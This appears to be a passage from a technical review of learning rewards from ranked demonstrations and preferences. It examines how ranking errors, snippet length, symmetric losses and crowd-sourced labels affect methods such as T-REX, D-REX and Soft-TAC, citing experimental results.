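Nishimori and colleagues use this property to derive a guarantee about the policy. If preferences agree with the true reward, the data cover every possible pair and the reward model can represent any function, then minimising a common symmetric loss ranks all actions correctly. A policy trained on that reward, with a penalty for straying from a starting policy, then improves on the starting policy. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and flips that do not depend on the pair. The paper acknowledges these limits. The guarantee also applies only to single choices, and the improvement is over the starting policy, not the best demonstration. The flip derivation shows that the ordinary ranking loss also ranks actions correctly under the same assumptions, so any practical advantage of the symmetric loss must come from how it handles limited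 data or limited models.

Their experiment with handwritten digits suggests this advantage can be large. The network was trained on 10,000 pairs of images, with labels that tended to favour the larger digit, and then predicted which of two new images showed the larger digit. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
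|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |

With 40 percent of the pairs flipped, the ranking loss did barely better than guessing, although with unlimited data it would still have learned the right order. The network made 100 passes through the data, so memorisation is a likely cause of the poor result. The unhinged loss, which is symmetric, did poorly even without flips, so symmetry alone is not enough to make a loss work well.

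The differences were much smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained a language model on 20,000 comparisons in a single pass. On a dataset of dialogues, another model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers 84.5 percent of the time with the ordinary loss and no flips, and 79.6 percent of the time with 40 percent flips. With the sigmoid loss, the figures were 85.8 and 82.1 percent. The shorter training may explain why the ordinary loss did so well despite the flips, but the experiments also differ in model and task.

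### The soft Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far a reward's ordering of trajectory pairs agrees with a person's, using a version of Kendall's tau. Tau jumps whenever a pair changes order and is otherwise flat, so it gives training no slope to follow. Muslimani and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve, which gives a loss for each pair of

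1 − tanh(αz)

where z is again the gap in the direction of the label and α sets how steep the curve is. They call the resulting method Soft-TAC. Its loss equals 2/(1 + e^(2αz)), so it is the sigmoid loss with different scaling.

The theory nevertheless covers flip rates that vary from pair to pair, as they do when people confuse similar trajectories more often than very different ones. If the rate stays below one half on every pair, and some reward in the model orders all the clean pairs correctly, then as α grows without limit, the same reward minimises the expected loss on noisy and clean labels. The requirement that rates stay below one half excludes the concentrated errors in the two-feature example, where 12 of 20 upright labels were wrong. In that example, any symmetric loss would also give staying upright a negative weight and keep making it more negative.

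Soft-TAC's loss is nearly flat where a prediction strongly contradicts a label, so that label has little effect on training. In the five-item example with one wrong label, the gradient from the wrong label fell to about 0.0006, and the weight rose to about 2.3. But if the model starts out strongly wrong, correct labels also have little effect.

The larger experiments used α = 1, far from the theorem's limit, and did not deliberately flip any preferences, so they do not test noise tolerance directly. On Lunar Lander, with 148 comparisons by one person, policies trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the ranking loss. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. On Hopper, with ratings from six people, the average return was 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for the ranking loss. Both are about what the hopper would earn by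 balancing in place, while a policy trained on the true reward reached 2,540.

The difference was clearer in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons labelled by lap time to learn how strongly to reward progress along the track. The ranking loss gave progress a weight of about 0.5 and Soft-TAC about 7. The two rewards agreed with the labels almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.965 and 0.97, but the Soft-TAC policies averaged 270.7 seconds a lap and the ranking-loss policies 277.7. All other reward weights were fixed, so the size of the learned weight mattered as well as its sign. A cap on return gaps could do harm here, because nothing rescales the learned term before it is added to the others.

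### A failure without any wrong labels

Poor results can also come from correct rankings. Kim and colleagues prove this with a task that has a single choice among three actions. The best action has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. One demonstrator always takes the best action, and one always takes the third. The other two demonstrators take the best action, for example, one time in twenty and the second action the rest of the time. The four demonstrators' average true returns are 1, 0, 0.05 and 0.05.

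The learner receives three correct comparisons, which rank the best demonstrator and each of the middling ones above the worst. The ranking is incomplete because none of them compares the best demonstrator with the middling ones. The proof also restricts the learned rewards to non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so increasing the reward for one action requires reducing it for another.

In two of the three comparisons, the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly takes the second action. The true reward fits these two comparisons poorly because it gives the middling demonstrators only 0.05 more than the worst, and its total ranking loss is 1.65. Giving all the reward to the second action lowers the loss to 1.35, and Kim and colleagues prove that this is the only minimum. The learned reward then gives the best and worst demonstrators the same score. A policy trained on it always takes the second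 action and earns a true return of zero, which equals the worst demonstrator's return and is below the demonstrations' average of 0.275.

Adding the two missing comparisons, which rank the best demonstrator above each middling one, fixes the failure. With one-in-twenty middling demonstrators, the loss is then lowest at the true reward. The example does not show that T-REX would fail in ordinary use, because T-REX normally trains on every pair in a complete ranking and does not force its rewards to add up to a fixed total. The best demonstrator here is also optimal, so no policy could outperform it.

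The example shows that a policy can perform far worse than its demonstrations even when every label is correct. This is consistent with D-REX's sufficient condition for extrapolation, which depends on the error in the learned reward, whatever its cause. An experimenter can attribute a failed run to ranking errors only by comparing it with a second run that uses the same demonstrations and pairs but correct labels.

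## How the number of demonstrations and training pairs changes tolerance

Each T-REX reward network for the robot tasks trains on 5,000 labelled snippet pairs, but these labels may all come from a ranking of only nine demonstrations. The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether correct labels will outweigh wrong ones, and so to how many ranking errors the method can tolerate.

### Demonstrations, labels and snippets

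Each snippet pair gets its label from the two trajectories it came from. The table shows the numbers of ranked trajectories, trajectory labels and snippet pairs for a single reward network in several settings from the T-REX and D-REX papers. The last column and the D-REX label counts are calculated.

| Method and task | Ranked trajectories | Labels on trajectory pairs | Snippet pairs | Snippet pairs per label |
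|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, Hopper, smallest set | 9 | 36 | 5,000 | 139 |
| T-REX, Hopper, largest set | 18 | 153 | 5,000 | 33 |
| T-REX, Ant, largest set | 40 | 780 | 5,000 | 6 |
| T-REX, most Atari games | 12 | 66 | 6,000 | 91 |
| D-REX, robot tasks | 100 | about 2,600 | 5,000 | 2 |
| D-REX, Atari games | 100 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10 |

D-REX has far more labels because it generates its own trajectories, but the labels are not separate judgements. On Atari, Brown and colleagues used five levels of random action and recorded 20 trajectories at each. Five levels form only ten pairs, and the assumed order of each pair of levels determines the labels for 400 pairs of trajectories.

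The 36 labels from a ranking of nine demonstrations are not fully independent either. Nine demonstrations can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking can carry about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent yes-or-no judgements could.

### Why more snippets do not correct the ranking

Each 1,000-step Hopper demonstration contains 951 different 50-step snippets, so nine demonstrations could supply about 33 million snippet pairs. If the ranking swaps two adjacent demonstrations, about one label in 36 is wrong, whether T-REX draws 5,000 snippet pairs or all 33 million.

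Extra snippets can still improve the reward by showing the network more of each demonstration and by helping to average out the separate errors that arise when a good demonstration contains a bad passage.

Testing the network on held-out snippet pairs does not reveal ranking errors. On Atari, D-REX holds out 20 percent of its pairs and stops training when the network no longer improves on them. These pairs come from the same trajectories as the training pairs, so the same wrong trajectory label affects both sets, and a network that has learned the error will also do well on the held-out pairs. Detecting the error would take an independent judgement of the same trajectories.

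### What more judgements can do

Asking several people to compare the same two demonstrations can correct ranking errors if their judgements are independent. If each person is wrong 15 percent of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 6 percent of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 2.7 percent of the time. If each person is wrong 40 percent of the time, a vote of five is still wrong 32 percent of the time, and it takes about 65 people to reduce the error to 5 percent. Voting doesn't help if most people misjudge the pair for the same reason.

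More demonstrations can also help, because each one takes part in more comparisons. The simplified version of T-REX with one free score per demonstration ranks demonstrations by how many comparisons they win. Suppose independent flips reverse 15 percent of the labels, and two demonstrations are a quarter of the ranking apart. With nine demonstrations, these two are two places apart, and their win counts put them in the wrong order about 18 percent of the time, counting ties as half an error. With 41 demonstrations, they are ten places apart, and the error rate falls to about 1.5 percent. This happens because the expected difference in wins grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, while its random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

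*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a similar effect for a set of items in which every pair is compared once, with noisy outcomes drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. As the set grows, the item with the most wins comes arbitrarily close to the true best in expected reward. The bound is far too loose to be useful for nine demonstrations, and finding the best item in a set is easier than extrapolating beyond it.

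These benefits depend on errors being independent from one pair to the next. If someone ranks 41 demonstrations in a single list and puts 15 percent of the pairs in the wrong order, the win counts reproduce the same faulty list. Adding demonstrations within the same range of quality also makes neighbours in the ranking more alike, so people are likely to confuse them more often.

Neither the T-REX paper nor the D-REX paper measures how tolerance changes with the number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues swapped the ranks of demonstrations only in the Hopper set of nine, and their larger sets also contained better demonstrations. The D-REX experiments included no deliberately corrupted rankings. A useful test would add demonstrations without changing their range of quality, then compare T-REX's performance at several error rates.

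### How much extra data random errors require

Suppose people choose the better of two similar snippets slightly more than half the time. Random flips with probability p shrink this small lead by the factor 1 − 2p derived earlier. The random variation in the share of correct labels hardly changes, and it falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect the better snippet as reliably as before, a learner therefore needs more labels by a factor of about

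1/(1 − 2p)²

The factor is 2 when p is 15 percent and 25 when p is 40 percent. It is the square of the factor in Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, as expected if errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

The cost is higher when people would usually agree without the flips, because clean labels then vary little and the flips add most of the variation. If a share q of clean labels favours the better snippet and a share q′ does so after the flips, the full factor for estimating q equally precisely is

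q′(1 − q′) / [q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)²]

| Flip probability | Extra data if q is close to 50% | Extra data if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 15% | 2 times | 3.9 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 68 times |

These calculations assume that flips are independent, that every pair has the same flip probability, and that the learner is given this probability when it estimates q. They also leave out memorisation.

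By the lower factor, 36 independent labels with 15 percent flips are equivalent to about 18 clean ones, and with 40 percent flips they are equivalent to between one and two. The same factor would greatly overstate the value of 5,000 snippet pairs, because the snippets share their labels. At 40 percent flips, it would give the equivalent of 200 clean labels. Brown and colleagues contrast the 66 comparisons needed to rank 12 Atari demonstrations with an earlier method that used 3,400 preference labels. If 40 percent of the labels were independently wrong in both cases, the 3,400 would be equivalent to about 136 clean labels and the 66 to fewer than three.

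Comparisons between similar options also require more data, even when no labels are deliberately flipped. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the reward lost when a learner chooses the action with the highest predicted reward instead of the best one. The bound falls faster with more comparisons if people clearly prefer the best action in most situations. If the true reward is very smooth, halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons when almost all preferences are clear, and about 64 times as many without any assumption about how clear they are.

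The theorem covers single choices, whereas a robot makes a long sequence of them. It also requires wrong labels to become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward grows. This condition fits people who hesitate between similar options but excludes uniform flips, which reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

### How quickly correct comparisons narrow the possible rewards

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues calculate that a handful of comparisons can eliminate almost every wrong reward, again treating the reward as a weighted sum of features. If one trajectory ranks above another, the weights must give it the higher return, so each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, which form a half-space.

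In the earlier example with metres travelled and seconds upright, ranking B above A rules out negative weights on distance, and ranking C above B rules out negative weights on time upright. These two comparisons leave a quarter of the original candidates. Ranking C above A rules out no more candidates, because the first two comparisons already imply it.

Brown and colleagues calculate that a random comparison removes half of the remaining candidates on average. Removing x percent of them then takes

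k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

comparisons. For 99 percent, k is about 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

This is optimistic even when every comparison is correct. The proof assumes for simplicity that wrong candidates are spread evenly over the comparisons that could eliminate them. A candidate close to the true reward agrees with it on most comparisons, so it is hard to eliminate. With two features and comparisons in random directions, the average share of candidates left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons therefore leave an average of 12.5 percent, and it takes 99 to reduce this to 1 percent. Halving is a better approximation when the reward has many more features than there are comparisons.

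The calculation also assumes that the true reward determines every ranking. If each comparison has an independent 15 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.85⁷, or 32 percent. In the other 68 percent of cases, at least one wrong comparison eliminates the true reward, and later comparisons cannot restore it. Adding comparisons makes this more likely, and with ten, the chance that all are right falls to 20 percent.

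T-REX tolerates more errors because its ranking loss penalises a reward for each disagreement without eliminating it, so 32 percent is not an estimate of how often T-REX succeeds. Allowing for errors still requires more comparisons, and information theory gives a rough minimum. A correct comparison that splits the candidates evenly provides one bit of information, but one with a 15 percent chance of error provides only 0.39 bits. It would therefore take about 17 or 18 comparisons at a 15 percent error rate, and about 240 at 40 percent, to narrow the candidates as much as seven correct comparisons do.

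Brown and colleagues acknowledge that random comparisons based on the true reward are unavailable in practice, so D-REX uses its automatic ranking instead.

### Experiments with noisy labels

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports the largest of these experiments, which concerns language models. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them so that each answer appeared in only one comparison. For the noisy condition, they drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels. The errors were independent, unlike those in labels on T-REX snippets, and were most likely in pairs with similar rewards.

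The researchers then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. They also tried giving more weight to answers with high predicted rewards, but did not train a policy.

With clean labels, the largest gain in true reward followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the researchers selected the best answer, this curve explained 99 percent of the variation for each of the two model sizes they also tested with noisy labels. With noisy labels, it explained 95 percent for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger one. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the reward.

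A curve this flat suggests that a large dataset can tolerate a considerable loss of information. By the lower factor above, uniform flips at 33.6 percent would make 300,000 labels worth about 32,000 clean ones, but the square root of the logarithm of the label count would fall by only 9 percent. The same flips would make 36 labels worth about four, and the experiment provides no evidence that learning works with so few.

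In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested numbers of comparisons closer to those in T-REX. Their method ranks the comparisons themselves by how strongly a person prefers the winner, for example by treating faster responses as a sign of stronger preferences. In one experiment, they trained small networks on 25 to 50 comparisons between artificial items with 20 attributes each. The table shows the average percentage of new comparisons the networks predicted correctly over 100 runs.

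| Training method and data | 25 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss, all preferences correct | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Ranking loss, about 8% of preferences wrong | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| ResponseRank, strengths in the correct order | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| ResponseRank, response times shuffled | 65.9 | 69.0 |

With the ranking loss, 8 percent wrong preferences made no clear difference, while halving the number of comparisons lowered performance by five to seven percentage points. The wrong preferences were again generated with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they mostly affected similar items. Wrong labels on very different items could do more damage.

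In the last row, all the preferences were correct, but corrupting the response times alone made ResponseRank less accurate than the ordinary ranking loss. Doubling the number of comparisons improved ResponseRank's accuracy by only three points, compared with seven for the ranking loss with correct preferences. The experiment did not include policy training.

Kaufmann and colleagues also note that shorter lists sometimes make ResponseRank more robust to noisy signals. These lists rank comparisons by strength, whereas T-REX ranks demonstrations by quality. A comparison wrongly placed at the top of a list of 16 can be in the wrong order relative to 15 others, but in a list of two it can be in the wrong order relative to only one. Longer lists also contain more information, however. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained language reward models with a fairly clean signal, the agreement among four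 annotators, performance improved as the maximum list length rose from two to five.

The same language experiments show that more labels may not help if a model trains on them too many times. Each training comparison used one annotator's judgement, while the test used the combined judgement of several. After three passes through the data, a model trained with the ordinary ranking loss reached 71.0 percent test accuracy using a tenth of the training set and 70.9 percent using all of it. With two passes, accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.2 percent. The three-pass model may have memorised individual judgements, which could explain the difference, but it did improve with more data on a separate benchmark, from 33.2 to 52.6 percent.

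In separate experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task. They used 4,000 training comparisons per task, with preferences and their strengths taken from the true rewards. ResponseRank generally produced better policies than the ordinary ranking loss, but with five runs per setting, the differences often fell within the margin of error.

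## How snippet length changes tolerance

T-REX trains on some wrong labels even when its ranking is perfect, because a short snippet from the better trajectory can be worse than a snippet from the other one. For example, a hopper that travels further overall may stumble for a moment. If T-REX cuts its snippet from the stumble, it still labels that snippet as better. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that cutting makes the labels noisy, but they did not measure how many are wrong. The cropping error is the fraction of snippet pairs in which the snippet from the truly better trajectory has the lower true return.

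### Combining ranking and cropping errors

A snippet label is wrong if the ranking has the two trajectories in the wrong order, or if cropping has reversed which piece is better, but not if both have happened, because the two mistakes then cancel. If the pair error rate is p, the cropping error is q, and the two are independent, then

total error = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Longer snippets have a lower cropping error because good and bad moments average out. As a simplified model, suppose the reward at each step varies randomly and independently of the other steps, and the better trajectory's mean reward is 0.1 standard deviations higher (an illustrative value, not one measured in Hopper). Over L steps, the better trajectory's expected lead grows in proportion to L, while the random variation in the difference grows only with the square root of L. The cropping error is then the probability that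 a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.1√(L/2) standard deviations below its mean.

| Snippet length | Cropping error, independent steps | Total with 15% ranking errors | Cropping error, correlated steps | Total with 15% ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 31% | 37% | 45% | 46% |
| 200 steps | 16% | 26% | 41% | 43% |
| 1,000 steps | 1% | 16% | 30% | 36% |

The model still gives a small error at 1,000 steps because it defines "better" as having a higher long-run average. But if demonstrations last 1,000 steps and their true returns determine the correct order, a snippet that covers the whole demonstration has no cropping error.

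The steps in a real snippet are seldom independent. A hopper that is moving fast at one step is almost certainly still moving fast at the next, so a snippet contains less information than the same number of independent steps. The columns for correlated steps assume a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, 0.81 between steps two apart, and so on. A 1,000-step snippet is then about as reliable as 53 independent steps.

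Repetition can reduce the cropping error. If a gait repeats every 25 steps, a 50-step snippet covers two full cycles wherever it starts, so the highs and lows within each cycle cancel. Doubling the gap between the trajectories to 0.2 standard deviations also reduces the error, by as much as making the snippets four times longer.

### Why the two errors are not interchangeable

In the model with independent steps, a ranking with 15 percent of its pairs wrong produces the same total error with 50-step snippets as a ranking with 36 percent wrong does with 1,000-step snippets. The second ranking is still much worse, because ranking errors stay the same across snippets while cropping errors vary.

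With a cropping error of 31 percent, about 96 of the 139 snippet pairs from any two Hopper demonstrations have correct labels if the two demonstrations are ranked correctly, and about 43 if they are not. In both cases the majority supports the given order. Longer snippets would enlarge that majority for every pair of demonstrations, including the wrongly ordered ones, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking.

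Longer snippets can still help the learner when data are limited. With 15 percent ranking errors, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 27 percentage points for 50-step snippets and by 48 points for 200-step snippets. Chance and memorisation can hide the smaller lead more easily.

The formula probably overstates the total error when people make the ranking errors. People mostly confuse trajectories of similar quality, and for those the cropping error is close to 50 percent whichever order the ranking gives. If every wrongly ordered pair were an exact tie, ranking errors would add nothing to the total, which would stay at 31 percent in the 50-step example instead of rising to 37.

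Averaging over snippets fails if the cropping error exceeds 50 percent, which can happen when one rare event decides the ranking. For example, a careful driver might earn one point in each of 1,000 steps, while a faster driver earns 1.1 points a step but loses two points a step during a 50-step crash in the middle. The careful driver wins by 1,000 points to 945, yet about 90 percent of 50-step snippets from the faster drive miss the crash and score higher than any snippet from the careful one. T-REX would label all of those snippets as worse. Adding more snippets would only reinforce the mistaken conclusion that the faster driving was bad, even though the ranking is correct.

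### The lengths T-REX and D-REX use

Brown and colleagues used short snippets in almost all their experiments with both methods.

| Method and task | Length | Further processing |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX, robots | 50 steps | none |
| T-REX, most Atari games | 50 to 100 observations | better snippet starts no earlier |
| T-REX, Enduro | nearly the whole game | keeps one frame in every 3 to 6 |
| D-REX, robots | at most 50 steps, no minimum | none |
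| D-REX, Atari games | 50 to 200 frames | better snippet starts no earlier; keeps one observation in 4 |

Brown and colleagues do not explain the choice of 50 steps, and neither paper compares different lengths on the robots. On Hopper, 50 steps last 0.4 seconds, a twentieth of a demonstration.

D-REX allows even shorter snippets on the robots. If every length from 1 to 50 steps were equally likely, cropping error in the model with independent steps would average 37 percent, compared with 31 percent for a fixed length of 50. D-REX partly compensates by discarding pairs of trajectories whose levels of random action differ by less than 0.3, so the remaining pairs tend to differ more in quality.

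Brown and colleagues report that short snippets failed only in Enduro, a racing game, where the resulting policy scored no points. They switched to 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, removing up to five frames from the start of each and keeping only some of the rest. The resulting policy averaged 586.8 points, while the best demonstration scored 84.

However, short snippets do not always fail on Enduro. The D-REX paper describes the same 50-to-200-frame procedure for all its Atari games, and D-REX averaged 247.9 points on Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 134. D-REX also had more trajectories, more snippet pairs and a different source of rankings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

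### Requiring the better snippet to start later

On most Atari games, T-REX first cuts a snippet from the worse trajectory, then one of equal length from the better trajectory, starting at the same time or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both starting points freely. They suggest this is probably because the rule prevents comparisons between a late part of a bad game and an early part of a good one, and because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

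The second effect gives the network information that does not come from the ranking. If two games are equally long and the starting points are otherwise random, the snippet labelled better starts a quarter of a game later on average. Even with a random ranking, the labels would therefore teach the network that later states are better. In a game where surviving and advancing earn points, such a reward might be enough to beat poor demonstrations. T-REX may therefore tolerate more ranking errors on these games than its ranking loss alone would allow, although no experiment has tested this. When snippets are nearly complete games, one cannot start much later than the other, so Enduro, where T-REX later failed with crowdsourced rankings, did not have this protection.

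The same bias is a problem when a player's position can get worse. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) describe two lost games, one slightly less bad than the other. Under the rule, a snippet from the end of the less bad game, when the player is far behind, can count as better than a snippet from the start of the other game, when the score is still level. They argue that the rule prevents the learned reward from falling below its initial level, so the reward cannot represent a position worse than the starting one.

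### What long snippets leave open

Comparing whole trajectories avoids cropping errors but provides little information about which states produced the reward. The ranking loss depends only on each trajectory's total predicted reward, so a network can rank two 1,000-step trajectories correctly by giving a large reward to a single state that occurs only in the better one. Nine demonstrations provide only 36 pairs to compare, for up to 9,000 recorded states.

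With short snippets, the network has to find differences throughout the demonstrations. But T-REX labels every part of the better demonstration as better, so the labels don't show which parts are good. A person who judged each snippet separately would provide that information. T-REX's labels for short snippets are therefore more specific than its labels for whole trajectories, but more of them are wrong.

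*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) first estimates a return for the whole trajectory, then trains the network to give each snippet a share of that return in proportion to its length. A 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step trajectory with an estimated return of 1,000 gets a target of 50. This avoids wrongly labeling one snippet as better than another, but it still assumes that reward is spread evenly over the trajectory.

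### Comparing whole games in SPLASH

Crowley and colleagues developed SPLASH for long tasks with several stages and tested it on a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of boats. They argue that a snippet can show a robot's repetitive gait many times, but snippets from a long game may show different stages that are not meaningful to compare. For example, one snippet might show a boat guarding its flag and another might show a boat attacking.

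SPLASH generates its ranking by adding random actions, as D-REX does, but it compares whole games and keeps one state in every 40. At ten simulation steps a second, this reduces a 750-second game to about 188 states. SPLASH also removes any pair in which the higher-ranked game has a lower score or a worse outcome. This filter works better on whole games, since a final score may have little to do with any particular snippet. However, it requires score information, which T-REX does not. To compensate for the skipped states, SPLASH penalises abrupt changes in the learned reward.

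Crowley and colleagues trained SPLASH and D-REX on 256,000 pairs each. SPLASH's predicted returns were closer than D-REX's to the true returns at every performance level, including levels better than those in the training data. During a sample game, SPLASH's reward rose and fell with the score, while D-REX's was too noisy to show clearly which side was gaining an advantage.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from using whole games. Crowley and colleagues removed, one at a time, the score filter, the smoothing and a separate comparison of first and last states, but they did not test SPLASH with snippets. They also did not train a policy on the learned reward. The boats they later tested on the Charles River used a policy that imitated human players, so the experiments do not show whether SPLASH's reward would lead to extrapolation.

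### Swapped rankings in TROFI

TROFI (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) applies T-REX to a fixed dataset, without letting the robot practise. It learns a reward from random snippets of equal length, uses that reward to score every step in the dataset, and trains a policy on the scored data. Sestini and colleagues do not report or vary the snippet length, but they tested a faulty ranking.

The researchers ranked a tenth of the trajectories by true return, then randomly swapped the positions of 20 percent of those. The paper does not specify whether the swaps could exchange any two trajectories or only neighbours. Swapping any two would put about 13 percent of pairs in the wrong order, while swapping only neighbours would produce far fewer errors. The scores are normalised averages over five training runs.

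| Task | Correct ranking | Swapped ranking | Imitation without a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed medium and expert data | 92.5 | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Three-dimensional game | 34.5 | 33.8 | 33.8 |

On HalfCheetah, the learned reward was still useful after the swaps, since the policy scored well above plain imitation. The game provides almost no evidence of tolerance, because TROFI only matched imitation with the swapped ranking, and Sestini and colleagues obtained 33.1 by giving every step the same reward.

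Neither result shows at what point the method fails. A score of 90 on HalfCheetah probably does not beat the best demonstration, because the data included expert trajectories and imitating a purely expert dataset scored 105.2.

### Experiments that vary the length

No published experiment appears to have varied the snippet length in T-REX or D-REX while also adding ranking errors. Several related studies vary the length of the segments that people or simulated judges compare, but each segment gets its own label, so there is no cropping error.

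Longer segments gave better results in *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several judges with different priorities. It tested lengths of 50, 35 and 1 step, with 300 comparisons per judge. Learning still worked with the short segments, and the paper suggests that longer ones helped by providing more context. But in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), segments of 25 and 200 steps performed about equally well on most tasks with a simulated walking robot. The researchers expected the longer segments to do better, and suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short segment shows enough.

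*SP3O* (2026) mathematically analyses the choice of segment length for a method that trains a policy directly from preferences. If a judge can watch N steps in total, they can compare N/(2L) pairs of segments of length L. With 10,000 steps, they can compare 100 pairs of 50-step segments but only five pairs of 1,000-step segments. Very short segments leave a constant error because the judge has to guess what will happen afterwards, and long segments leave too few comparisons. The best length is therefore in between. T-REX does not face this trade-off, because a person ranks the whole demonstrations once and the number of judgements does not depend on how T-REX cuts them.

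In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that cropping itself can help. They took pairs of segments that a simulated judge had labelled correctly, cut a slightly shorter piece from each, and kept the original label, as T-REX does. With 100 comparisons on a walking task, this improved learning both with and without SURF's other main technique. The extra variety evidently outweighed any wrong labels that cropping introduced. However, they made only small cuts, assuming these would not change a judge's preference, whereas T-REX keeps a twentieth of each Hopper demonstration.

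*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) comes closest to testing length and noise together. It used 30 randomly generated delivery tasks on a grid, segments of 1 to 20 steps, and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. The labels either always favoured the segment with the higher total reward or came from the Bradley-Terry formula, which sometimes favours the other one. It then measured how often the learned reward produced a nearly optimal policy.

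With error-free labels, longer segments generally led to better policies. Kendall's tau between segment length and performance averaged 0.80 over the seven dataset sizes (p = 0.016). With noisy labels, the same test for a positive effect of length also gave p = 0.016. The researchers had suspected that longer segments would make it harder to tell which steps earned the reward, but expected them to provide information about more combinations of events.

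The noisy condition does not show how length affects tolerance at a fixed error rate, because the labels probably became more accurate as the segments grew. Longer segments tend to differ more in total reward, and labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula are wrong less often when that difference is large. In T-REX, snippet length does not affect whether a ranking is wrong.

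## Why tolerance differs between tasks: crowd-ranked Atari games

T-REX can outperform its best demonstration on one task with more than a third of its labels wrong, but fail to do so on another with only a fifth wrong. Brown and colleagues found this when they replaced the correct rankings for eight Atari games with the judgements of paid online workers. Unlike the artificial swaps, which covered only Hopper, these were real human mistakes on games that differ widely.

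### How the workers ranked the games

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 complete games by an agent at successive points in its training. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two recordings side by side, and chose the better performance or "Not Sure".

Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each of the 66 pairs and used the most common answer as the label. They dropped a pair if two answers tied for first place or if "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 labelled pairs per game. They trained T-REX with the same settings as before, hiding the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward network so that it could not rely on them.

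The crowd's accuracy was expected to be a worst case, because the workers had not produced the demonstrations themselves and some might click at random. The table lists the games from the most to the least accurate labels. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX with crowd rankings | T-REX with correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
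| Breakout | 88.1% (52 of 59) | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% (50 of 59) | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% (45 of 56) | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% (43 of 54) | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% (45 of 58) | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% (44 of 58) | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% (34 of 54) | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Enduro | 58.6% (34 of 58) | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |

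The paper's main text gives the range of accuracy as 63 to 88 percent, but this leaves out Enduro, which is listed at 58.6 percent in the table. Enduro has the least accurate labels of any game and is also one of the failures.

The low accuracy on Beam Rider is surprising given that six workers voted on each pair. If each worker independently picked the better game 55 percent of the time, the majority would be right on about 63 percent of the pairs where the vote did not tie. The workers may therefore have been close to guessing, or many of them may have shared the same wrong idea of good play, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations.

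Each T-REX score is the best of three trained policies' averages over 30 games, which makes success look more reliable than it is. If only a third of training runs beat the best demonstration, the best of three would still do so about 70 percent of the time. Picking the best policy also requires the true score, which someone who needs to learn a reward does not have. The failures are stronger evidence, because all three policies must have fallen short.

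### No single threshold fits

With crowd rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. On Pong, it met the easier standard of beating the average demonstration score, which was −15.6.

Beam Rider and Enduro had almost equally poor labels. Beam Rider, a game about shooting down alien ships, had 34 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, and T-REX scored 2.6 times as much as the best demonstration. Enduro had 34 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, but T-REX scored almost nothing, although with correct rankings it scored seven times as much as the best demonstration.

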